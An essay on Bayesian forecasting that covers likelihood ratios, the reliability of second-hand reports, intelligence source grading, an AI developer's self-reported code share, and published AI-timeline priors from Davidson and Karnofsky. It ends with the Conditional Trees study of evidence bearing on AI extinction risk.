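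Suppose a condition has a base rate of 1%, and a positive result raises its probability to 70% on test A alone or 20% on test B alone. Test A raises the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of 231, and test B raises them from 1:99 to 1:4, a ratio of about 25. If the tests are independent given whether the condition is present, multiplying both ratios by the prior odds gives about 58:1, or a probability of 98.3%. The separate probabilities seem unimpressive because each already includes the low base rate.

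Piccione and Rubinstein put similar questions to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia. They explained conditional independence in plain language and called the trait "very" rare instead of giving a percentage. Of 93 students who saw the 70% and 20% figures, only 3% gave an answer of 91% or more, the correct range if the base rate is at most 5%. In another version, with tests at 80% and 60%, 1% answered correctly.

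Most of the students used a simple formula. In the version with 70% and 20%, one in five averaged the two numbers and answered 45%. Another 14% of students multiplied them and answered 14%, and a further 14% gave the higher figure, 70%. Only a fifth gave an answer above 70%, although a second positive result must raise the probability. The students received no reward for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim that these shares apply to people in general. But they report that many colleagues who knew probability theory were also surprised by the answer.

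Averaging may help explain both this result and correlation neglect. People who ignored the overlap in the container task averaged the four messages, which gave the shared estimate too much weight. Students who averaged 70% and 20% treated two independent tests like two opinions about the same evidence. Forecasters can make the same mistake by averaging the probabilities they would give after each of two events alone. If the events are conditionally independent, the right method is to multiply the two posterior odds and divide by the prior odds, since both posteriors include the base rate.

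The 98.3% probability assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that both tests sometimes react to the same harmless infection, and that among newborns who test positive on A, half of those with the trait and a quarter of those without it also test positive on B. A positive result on B then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 25, and the probability that a newborn who tests positive on both has the trait is 82%.

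## Unreliable sources and second-hand reports

In most of the examples so far, the forecaster knew that the event had happened. The party leader had resigned, and the company had hired a bank. But often the forecaster has only a report, such as a newspaper article saying that the leader will resign next week or a company's announcement of a test result that nobody else has seen. The evidence is then the report, which the source might have made even if the event never happened.

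Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied testimony in trials. They blame "no end of difficulties" in earlier research on a failure to separate an event from testimony about it. Reasoning from testimony to the event, and then from the event to guilt or innocence, is a cascaded inference in their terms.

### The likelihood ratio of a report

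Two numbers describe a source. Its hit rate is the probability that it reports an event that happened, and its false-report rate is the probability that it reports an event that didn't. Under each hypothesis, then,

P(report) = hit rate × P(event) + false-report rate × P(no event)

Dividing the two results gives the report's likelihood ratio. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, takes the formula from a 1971 paper by Schum and Du Charme.

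Suppose an event has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 8. A source reports the event 90% of the time when it happened and 20% of the time when it did not.

- If the hypothesis is true, the report has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.
- If the hypothesis is false, it has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.27, or about 2.8. If the hypothesis is false, two-thirds of the reports (0.18 out of 0.27) are about events that never happened.

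Both probabilities are weighted averages of the hit rate and the false-report rate, so neither can be above 0.9 or below 0.2. **No report from this source can have a likelihood ratio above 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5**, even if the event itself would prove the hypothesis. A forecaster who wants a higher cap should usually look for a source with fewer false reports. Raising the hit rate to 100% raises the cap only to 5, while cutting the false-report rate to 5% raises it to 18.

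A report's likelihood ratio depends on the event's probabilities under each hypothesis, not just on their ratio. Schum and Martin point out that 0.40 / 0.10 and 0.04 / 0.01 are both 4, but testimony about the rarer event is weaker evidence. If the event in the example had probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01, its ratio would still be 8, but the report's ratio would be only 0.256 / 0.207, or 1.2, because false reports would greatly outnumber true ones. The source would need a false-report rate of about 1% to bring the report's ratio back above 4.

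### Chains of reports

If a second source tells us what the first one reported, we can use the formula again, with the first report as the event. The table assumes a prior of 20%, and a hit rate of 90% and a false-report rate of 20% for every source in the chain.

| What the forecaster has | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 67% |
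| A report of it | 0.76 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 41% |
| A report of that report | 0.73 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 32% |
| One more link | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 27% |

Each link in a chain of reports multiplies the gap between the two probabilities by 0.7, the hit rate minus the false-report rate. It also lowers the cap on the likelihood ratio. Two links act like a single source with a hit rate of 83% and a false-report rate of 34%, so the ratio can't exceed about 2.4.

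For hearsay in court, Schum and Martin ask both whether the original speaker saw the event and whether that person made the statement at all, since the witness may have invented it. They find that a chain of reports can't be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. If a source that is right 99% of the time quotes one that is right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.49, and the limit is the same if the weaker source quotes the stronger one.

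### Discounting by feel

People rarely reason this way. Johnson asked 22 American soldiers trained as image interpreters to judge which of two urns a sample of balls came from. In the most lopsided pair, one urn was 95% red and the other 95% blue. An agent reported the colours, and Johnson told the soldiers that the agent was right 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. They picked the likelier urn almost every time, but they calculated the odds incorrectly. Nearly all of them said they worked out odds from the sample and then multiplied by the agent's reliability.

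With one red ball and an agent who is right 60% of the time, that rule gives odds of 19 × 0.6, or about 11:1. The correct odds are 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.4:1, and no report of a single ball from this agent can justify odds above 1.5:1. The soldiers' odds were less extreme than the rule implies, because they also underrated samples from perfectly reliable agents, but at 60% reliability their odds were still generally too high. A forecaster who makes the same mistake in the main example would multiply 8 by 0.9 and use 7.2 instead of 2.8.

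### When errors depend on the hypothesis

The formula so far assumes that the source's error rates are the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. If they differ, each hypothesis needs its own hit rate and false-report rate, and the fact that the source spoke is itself evidence.

Suppose the source is more likely to invent the event when the hypothesis is false, perhaps to hide that it is false. If the false-report rate is 20% when the hypothesis is true and 40% when it is false, the ratio falls from 2.8 to 0.76 / 0.45 = 1.7. If the second rate is 80%, the ratio falls to 0.94 and the report counts slightly against the hypothesis. This can happen even though the report makes the event more likely and the event favours the hypothesis. Schum and Martin give the example of a witness who places the defendant at the scene. The testimony favours the defendant's presence, and presence favours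 guilt, but because of what we know about the witness, the testimony may not favour guilt.

Errors can also raise a report's likelihood ratio above the cap. If the false-report rate is 20% when the hypothesis is true and 5% when it is false, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.135 = 5.6.

A report from a reluctant source is often stronger evidence than one from an eager source, even if the reluctant source's errors don't depend on the hypothesis. Suppose a government spokesman admits to an event only 30% of the time when it happened and 2% of the time when it didn't. His admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.244 / 0.048, or about 5, nearly twice that of the more talkative source. Schum and Martin similarly conclude that testimony from a poor observer who is reluctant to give it can be as strong as testimony from a good observer who is eager to.

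### Selective disclosure and silence

A source can mislead without reporting anything false. Suppose a drug company runs a trial that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The company never lies, but it publishes 90% of its successes and only 10% of its failures. A published success still has a likelihood ratio of 8, because the 90% cancels out of the numerator and denominator.

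The company's silence is also evidence. It stays silent with probability 0.26 if the drug works and 0.82 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.32. Silence is nearly as strong evidence against the drug as a published failure, which has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. It is weaker evidence if the company may not have run the trial. With a 50% chance that there was no trial, the ratio rises to 0.63 / 0.91 = 0.69.

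Silence from the reluctant spokesman is much weaker evidence. He would probably say nothing even if the event had happened, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.79. Silence is strong evidence against an event only if the source would have known about it and would probably have reported it.

Selection does more damage when the source can choose among several results. Suppose the company runs five independent trials and publishes only the best one. A drug that doesn't work has a 41% chance of at least one success, while a drug that works is almost certain to have one, so the published success has a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 8. If we know that the company ran five trials and would have published every success, a single published success means the other four trials failed. The ratio is then 8 × (0.2 / 0.9)^4, or about 0.02, so the five results together are strong evidence against the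 drug.

Schum and Martin extend this to witnesses who refuse to answer or claim not to remember. If the witness doesn't know, the answer is not evidence either way. If other evidence suggests that they are holding back, an evasive answer can be stronger evidence than knowing for certain whether the event happened, because the reason for hiding it may also bear on the case.

### Several reports of the same event

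Two reports of one event always depend on each other, even if the sources have never met, so they need a joint ratio. Suppose two sources each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-report rate of 20%, and make their mistakes independently. Both report the event with probability 0.81 if it happened and 0.04 if it didn't. Putting those two numbers in the formula gives a joint ratio of 0.656 / 0.117 = 5.6, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gives 7.9. The error grows quickly with more sources. Ten such reports can at most make us certain of the event, which has a ratio of 8, so their joint ratio is just under 8, but the product of their ratios is over 30,000.

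Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived likelihood ratios for any number of sources that confirm or contradict each other. In this example, if one source reports the event and the other denies it, the ratio is 0.104 / 0.153, or 0.68. Together the two reports are evidence against the event, because these sources falsely report it more often than they miss it.

If the second source copied the first, and would have done so whether or not the event had happened, its report adds no evidence. The likelihood ratio stays at 2.8 however many newspapers copy the same agency story this way. A copy adds evidence only if the newspaper was more likely to print the story if it was true than if it was false, for example because it made its own calls to check it.

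Schum and Martin also tested how people handle repeated testimony. When participants judged a large body of evidence as a whole, they tended to give nearly full weight to a second witness to the same event, and sometimes treated a witness who contradicted the first as confirming it. The mistakes disappeared when participants answered detailed questions about each step and the researchers combined the answers using the formulas.

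### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

Forecasters seldom know a source's error rates, but agreement between independent sources is evidence about those rates as well as about the claim itself. In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss a result they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. If several independent witnesses agree, we may end up more confident in a report that seemed implausible at first than in one that seemed plausible.

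An invented line-up shows how this can happen. The culprit is equally likely to be any one of the people in it. Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing who did it, and otherwise picks someone at random.

| People in the line-up | Prior for each person | After one witness names someone | After a second names the same person | Chance that each witness knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
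| 10 | 10% | 55% | 93% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 51% | 99% | 98% |

The less plausible accusation remains less plausible with one witness but becomes the more plausible one with two, because two people who are guessing will rarely pick the same person out of a hundred. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, apply similar reasoning to reports of different facts. They define coherence as the property of a set of facts that raises our confidence in the set, other things being equal, when independent and partly reliable sources report those facts.

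The result depends on how people guess. If witnesses who don't know the culprit all name the same notorious man, two accusations raise the probability that he is guilty from 1% to only 4%. Rumours about a famous company or politician may be weak evidence for the same reason, since people without inside knowledge tend to guess the same thing.

### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Sometimes a forecaster has a feeling about how far to trust a report but can't name a hit rate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence requires only one number, which is how many times more probable the report is if the event happened than if it didn't. For the source in the main example, this is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Dividing the top and bottom of the report's ratio by the false-report rate gives

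(4.5 × 0.8 + 0.2) / (4.5 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 3.8 / 1.35 = 2.8

This is the same answer as before. A source with rates of 45% and 10% would also give it, so the forecaster only has to judge the ratio of the two rates when the source makes a report. The separate rates still matter for working out what to infer when the source reports nothing.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule starts from a different number, the forecaster's new probability that the event happened. The probability of the hypothesis is then

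P(H | event) × new P(event) + P(H | no event) × new P(no event)

With a prior of 20%, the hypothesis has a probability of 67% if the event happened and 5% if it didn't. The report raises the event's probability from 24% to 59%. Jeffrey's rule then gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.59 × 67% + 0.41 × 5%, or about 41%, which matches the table of chains.

A forecaster using Jeffrey's rule who hears that the source catches 90% of events may set the event's probability to 90%, which gives 61% for the hypothesis. This neglects the event's base rate of 24%. The new probability in Jeffrey's rule already includes the prior and all earlier reports, so if two sources each seem to justify "70% likely", using the rule twice leaves the event at 70%. With virtual evidence, a second independent source raises it further. Both methods assume that the report bears on the hypothesis only through the event,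 so they don't work for a source whose errors depend on the hypothesis.

### Grading sources in intelligence work

Intelligence services have long graded their sources. The scale used by the US Army and NATO rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with F and 6 for cases that cannot be judged. Army instructions tell analysts to rate the two separately.

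Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested the system on 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated the reliability and accuracy ratings as independent. The captains relied much more on the accuracy rating than on the source's reliability when they judged whether a report was true. Each captain gave similar probabilities when retested two weeks later, but different captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade. A grade may therefore mean different things to the person who assigns it and the person who reads it.

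Samet also describes an Army field exercise in which fewer than half the reports had both ratings, and 74% of those that did were B2. A grade that common gives little information about any one report. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on accuracy. A diagram that took them through the decision step by step didn't help.

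Even if analysts applied the grades consistently, they couldn't use them in the formula. The reliability grade estimates how often a source's past reports turned out to be true, which depends on how common the events were. Our source with rates of 90% and 20% is right in 82% of its reports if the events happen half the time, but in only 19% if they happen one time in 20. With the same two rates, it could get a B on one subject and an E on another. The accuracy grade estimates whether the fact is true given everything else that is known, so it already includes the prior and other reports, and an analyst who treats it as new evidence counts them twice.

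Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. That probability would suit Jeffrey's rule, but a forecaster combining several reports would do better with the hit rate and false-report rate.

### A figure that a developer measured about itself

Forecasters often have to rely on an AI company's measurements of itself. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own count, and no outsider appears to have checked it.

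Let the hypothesis be that AI systems will do most of the research at leading AI companies by the end of 2028. The event is that an outside auditor with full access would also have found that AI writes more than 80% of a company's code. As a rough judgment, the event has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The 0.3 allows for the possibility that AI writes most of a company's code while people still choose and interpret the experiments. The event's likelihood ratio is then only about 2.7.

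The source's hit rate might be 90%, because Anthropic would very likely have published such a share if an auditor would have found it. The false-report rate is the chance that Anthropic would have published a figure this high if an auditor would have found a lower one. That could happen without dishonesty, because someone has to decide how to count code that a person heavily edited and whether to include files that a program generates automatically. The table shows how different false-report rates affect a forecaster with a prior of 20%.

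| False-report rate | Highest possible ratio | Ratio of the published figure | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 30% | 3 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 25% |

News stories that repeat the figure don't change these ratios. An audit would help, but not by much. If the auditor had a hit rate of 95% and a false-report rate of 5%, a confirmation would raise the middle ratio from 1.6 to 2.6, close to the limit of 2.7 that would apply if the event were certain. A bigger uncertainty is how often companies would reach this share even if the hypothesis were false. If that probability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, even a perfect audit would leave a ratio of only 1.3.

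Anthropic also chose which measurement to publish. A company can measure its use of AI by the share of code, the number of finished tasks, the hours saved and in many other ways, and at least one of these will probably look striking in any year of fast progress. A forecaster who thinks Anthropic picked the most impressive of several figures should raise the false-report rate only if the chosen figure might be wrong. If the figure is right but the others were unremarkable, the forecaster should instead replace the 0.3 with the probability that at least one measurement would look this impressive if the hypothesis is false.

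## Published AI forecasts that begin from a historical prior

The 20% prior in the Anthropic example was only an assumption. Davidson (2021) tries to derive a prior from history in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson estimates that in 2021 this person should give about an 8% probability to AGI by the end of 2036. Other assumptions he finds plausible give probabilities from 1% to 18%.

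### Laplace's rule

Davidson begins with a question from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days? The share of past successes is 100%, which is far too high an estimate if N is 3. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that at first every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1) / (N + 2) for the next one. This equals the share of sunrises after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the real days.

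Nobody developed AGI in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, so the probability of success in the next year is 1/66. The probability of failure is 65/66 in that year, 66/67 in the year after, and so on. Multiplying these fractions over 16 years gives 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule implies that, in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. A person who starts out that optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, because the failures are their only reason for doubt. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of AGI in the first ten years falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

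He is equally suspicious of the common argument that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By that reasoning, a building that has stood for a month will probably come down in about another month. This ignores our knowledge that most buildings last much longer.

### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. His formula is

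**probability that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/f + N/v)**

Here f is the first-trial probability, N is the number of failures so far and v is the number of "virtual successes", the imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before any real trial. The forecaster also counts enough virtual failures to make the success rate f, which gives v/f virtual trials in total. After N real failures, the success rate is v / (v/f + N), and dividing the top and bottom by v gives the formula. Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

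When v is 1, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (1/f + N + m − 1). With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the results are:

| First-trial probability | Probability for the next year, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

The failure to develop AGI so far lowers its estimated probability much more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who didn't. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's annual probability falls by a factor of 33, while a starting value of 1/300 falls by less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that those 64 years can't justify a probability much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

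The number of virtual successes, v, represents how sure the forecaster is of f. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. The next trial's probability falls to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks a fall to 1/600 is too large a response to 50 failures that weren't very surprising, and that 1/105 would make sense only for someone who had many closely similar past cases. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With f at 1/300, raising v from 0.5 to 1 raises the 2036 figure only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

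The starting date also matters little, within reason. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, lowers it to 3.1% if each year counts in proportion to technological progress. Technology changed very slowly for most of that time, so the years before 1956 add up to only about 139 modern ones. Counting every year equally would lower the estimate to 0.22%.

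### Reference classes for the first year

That leaves f, which Davidson calls the most important input and the hardest to pin down. He takes it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or, optimistically, 1/50 | Most informative |
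| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the class he trusts most, he lists 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he tries to allow for projects that failed. The second class works as a check, because a method that gave a high probability to every transformative technology scientists are working on would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

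He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess. He says that all of these arguments are fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Tripling his best guess raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 8.9%, and dividing it by three lowers the figure to 1.6%. The base rate depends on four different reference classes and on one person's judgment about which of them AGI resembles. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also notes in its explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) that the choice of reference classes makes a big difference to the result.

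### Years, researchers or computing power

So far a trial has been a calendar year, but a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single system.

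For research, he assumes that his calendar-year probabilities are right for a field that grows at 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of American research. AI has grown faster, and he prefers a figure of 11%, based on a count of published papers. That gives about 2.5 times as many trials per year, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The extra past failures lower the estimate, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

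Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. He bases this on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, in seven years. Total research roughly doubled over the same period. His estimate also depends on future spending. He gets 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Averaging in other methods, some of which start from the amount of computation in a human brain or in evolution, brings his central figure to 15%.

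The three definitions give 4%, 8% and 15%. For his overall estimate, he initially gives each definition a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then updates these weights on the failure to build AGI so far. The result is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For his low estimate of 1%, he sets f to 1/1,000, gives computing power no weight and assumes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. For his high estimate of 18%, he sets f to 1/100, puts most of the weight on research and computing power, and mostly starts counting in 2000.

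### Failure to date as a likelihood ratio

When Davidson updates those weights, he is in effect multiplying by likelihood ratios. For example, the hypothesis that AGI is impossible starts with a prior of 20%. The probability of 64 years without AGI is 1 if the hypothesis is true, and 299/363, or 0.82, if it is false and f is 1/300. The likelihood ratio in favour of "impossible" is therefore 1 / 0.82 = 1.2, which raises the hypothesis's probability from 20% to 23%. Including the hypothesis lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

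With f at 1/100, the 64 failures had a probability of 0.61 if AGI is possible, so someone who started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would raise it to 29%. Under Laplace's rule, the failures had a probability of only 1/65 if AGI is possible. The likelihood ratio is then 65, and the same person would raise the chance from 20% to 94%. Davidson considers such a large increase absurd after a few decades of research, and takes it as a further reason to keep f below 1/20.

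The same calculation compares two values of f. Six decades of failure have probability 0.61 if f is 1/100 and 0.94 if f is 1/1,000. A forecaster who started with equal weight on the two values would now give them 39% and 61%. The failures have shifted the odds from a fairly optimistic view toward a very pessimistic one by a factor of only about 1.5.

### Objections to repeated trials

Davidson's formula treats research like repeated draws from an urn whose contents never change, but real research builds on earlier work. The formula makes 1957, the first year, the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although nobody could have built AGI then.

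Davidson answers that a forecaster who thinks AGI had no real chance in the first decade can start counting in 1966. He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty. These models make early success very unlikely and shift probability to later decades. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years either way, requiring two achievements instead of one raises the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%. After 50 years, models in which the steps must happen in order give results within about a factor of two of the simple formula's. Finally, he argues that the results depend much more on the inputs than on the idea of trials, though he concedes that his case isn't conclusive.

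His models agree only if the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. The person in isolation can't rule out that only one is left. Someone who has followed the field may think there are more, which makes a big difference. Suppose three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of effort on each. Even with Laplace's very optimistic f of 1/2, each has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and the chance of all three is 0.8%.

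The independence assumption is also doubtful, and Davidson calls it "fairly unrealistic". If AGI needed 1,000 achievements and researchers had quickly completed 997 of them, most people would expect the last three to be fairly easy, but his model would treat the 997 successes as irrelevant. Steps in AI research probably share causes, such as more computing power, so a model with independent steps can be far too pessimistic.

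Another objection is that the method would assign a substantial probability to anything people have long hoped for, such as turning lead into gold by alchemy. Davidson replies that the inputs for alchemy would be different, because no serious scientific field is working on it, people have tried for much longer, and it is much more likely to be impossible. This is a fair answer, but it means the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's choice of inputs. Davidson suggests, as future work, testing the method on developments that people in 1920 expected to matter in the 20th century, so his report does not include a track record for the method.

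### The evidence Davidson leaves out

Davidson deliberately gives the person in isolation no information about AI systems' achievements, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, estimates of how far along the field is, or the opinions of AI researchers. He offers the prior as a starting point and suggests that someone who arrives at 5% could then ask whether the other evidence points to a higher probability, a lower one, or neither.

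The answer to that question gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. A forecaster who starts at 8% and decides that the evidence points higher might end up at 10%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.3, or at 60%, which implies a ratio of 17.

Davidson does put a number on one adjustment. AI systems in 2020 were so far from AGI that a reader might rule it out for the next five years. He suggests treating the absence of AGI by 2025 as if it had already happened, which lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. These figures imply that his prior gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving from 2021 to 2025, nearly half of the total for the 16 years. The likelihood ratio for five years without AGI is about 0.55, because those years had a 55% chance of passing without AGI if it was going to arrive by 2036, and a 100% chance if it wasn't.

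Deleting the five years through 2025 and rescaling the rest of the prior is a rough substitute for updating on the evidence itself. If the systems of 2020 were weak enough to rule out AGI by 2025, their weakness was also evidence against AGI in 2026 and, less strongly, in 2030. Rescaling treats that weakness as equally probable whether AGI was six years away or sixty. A forecaster in 2026 no longer needs to assume that AGI won't arrive by 2025, but still has to update the rest of the prior.

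### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses Davidson's report to judge how good an argument for early AI needs to be. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time, so his use of it is not an independent endorsement. He uses "transformative AI" mainly to mean systems that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

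Many people find such forecasts too wild to believe, and Karnofsky tries to turn this reaction into a prior. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google faces a low base rate, because there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none become Google. So the burden is on her to explain what makes her company different.

Karnofsky compares several ways of finding a base rate for transformative AI, including economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while this kind of AI could imply growth of 100% a year or more. He says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But growth accelerated over most of economic history, and one extrapolation of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He also considers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI, and finds that the worst of the hype was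 confined to the years from 1956 to 1973. These are different reference classes for the same question, not separate items of evidence, so a forecaster can average the estimates they give but can't multiply them together like likelihood ratios.

Karnofsky's own probabilities are more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Davidson's central estimates for the same dates are 8%, 13% and 20%. Karnofsky describes these as lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concludes that the burden of proof isn't enormous. He gives no likelihood ratios, but we can calculate the ones he would have needed to reach his probabilities from Davidson's prior. The table uses 10% for his "more than 10%".

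| When it arrives | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's probability | Karnofsky / Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2037 to 2060 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 2061 to 2100 | 7% | 17% | 2.4 |
| After 2100 or never | 80% | 33% | 0.4 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is proportional to how probable the additional evidence is in each row. The evidence that persuaded Karnofsky would have to be about 19 times as probable if transformative AI arrives between 2037 and 2060 as if it arrives after 2100 or never, and about six times as probable as if it arrives by 2036. The likelihood ratio for arrival by 2060 is 6.7, which is "substantial" on Kass and Raftery's first scale, while the ratio for arrival by 2036 is only 1.3.

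A burden of 6.7 is moderate, but the six-to-one preference for the middle decades over the next one is a strong claim that needs its own support. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since a system could automate research without doing every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. Karnofsky also did not say that he started from Davidson's numbers. He may have reached his forecast another way and used the prior only to check that it wasn't outlandish.

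### Whether this century is unusually influential

Karnofsky also makes the bolder claim that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. Only one can be the most important, so the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

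He replies that this century is unusual even before considering AI. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, so anyone who expects humanity's descendants to last for billions of years should think that we live near the very beginning. He thinks it reasonable to expect a lasting galaxy-wide civilization to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives any one of them a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He notes that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

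Moving from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, and moving to 30% takes about 430. Starting from 1 in 10 million, reaching 15% takes a ratio of about 1.8 million. The 10,000-fold difference between these priors comes from the facts about how early we live. Karnofsky already uses those facts to choose a narrower reference class, so he can't also count them as evidence.

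*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* argues from a tiny prior, and critics objected to that choice. One commenter noted that going from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a posterior of 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The paper treated informal arguments about AI risk as too weak to justify a ratio above about 100, but it let other informal considerations, such as humanity still living on a single planet, supply the rest. The commenter also pointed out that people who believe in a pivotal century already have those facts in mind when they discuss AI. They never started from 1 in 100 million, so it is misleading to tell them that the case for AI risk has to overcome that prior.

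The paper's author thought this complaint wasn't entirely fair, because leaving the facts out of the prior can be useful. Someone who first notices how improbable it would be to live so early might conclude that we live in a simulation, but they couldn't draw that inference if the prior already assumed we live early.

The commenter's practical objection seems harder to answer. Few people have experience judging a likelihood ratio of 1,000, let alone 100,000, and small errors in several enormous updates can put the result off by orders of magnitude. Starting from a prior that already includes the obvious facts leaves a gap of a few hundredfold, which is still large but easier to argue about.

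### Conditional Trees

Davidson gives a prior but no likelihood ratios. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) focused instead on evidence. They looked for events in the next few decades that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

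The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 21 were experts on AI or related risks. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability substantially. The team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, spending about a minute on each of the 75 and about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list. For every question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The team scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning its answer would remove on average. This score is close to the mutual information used in the essay on conditional forecasting.

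Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. For later dates they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could be due to chance.

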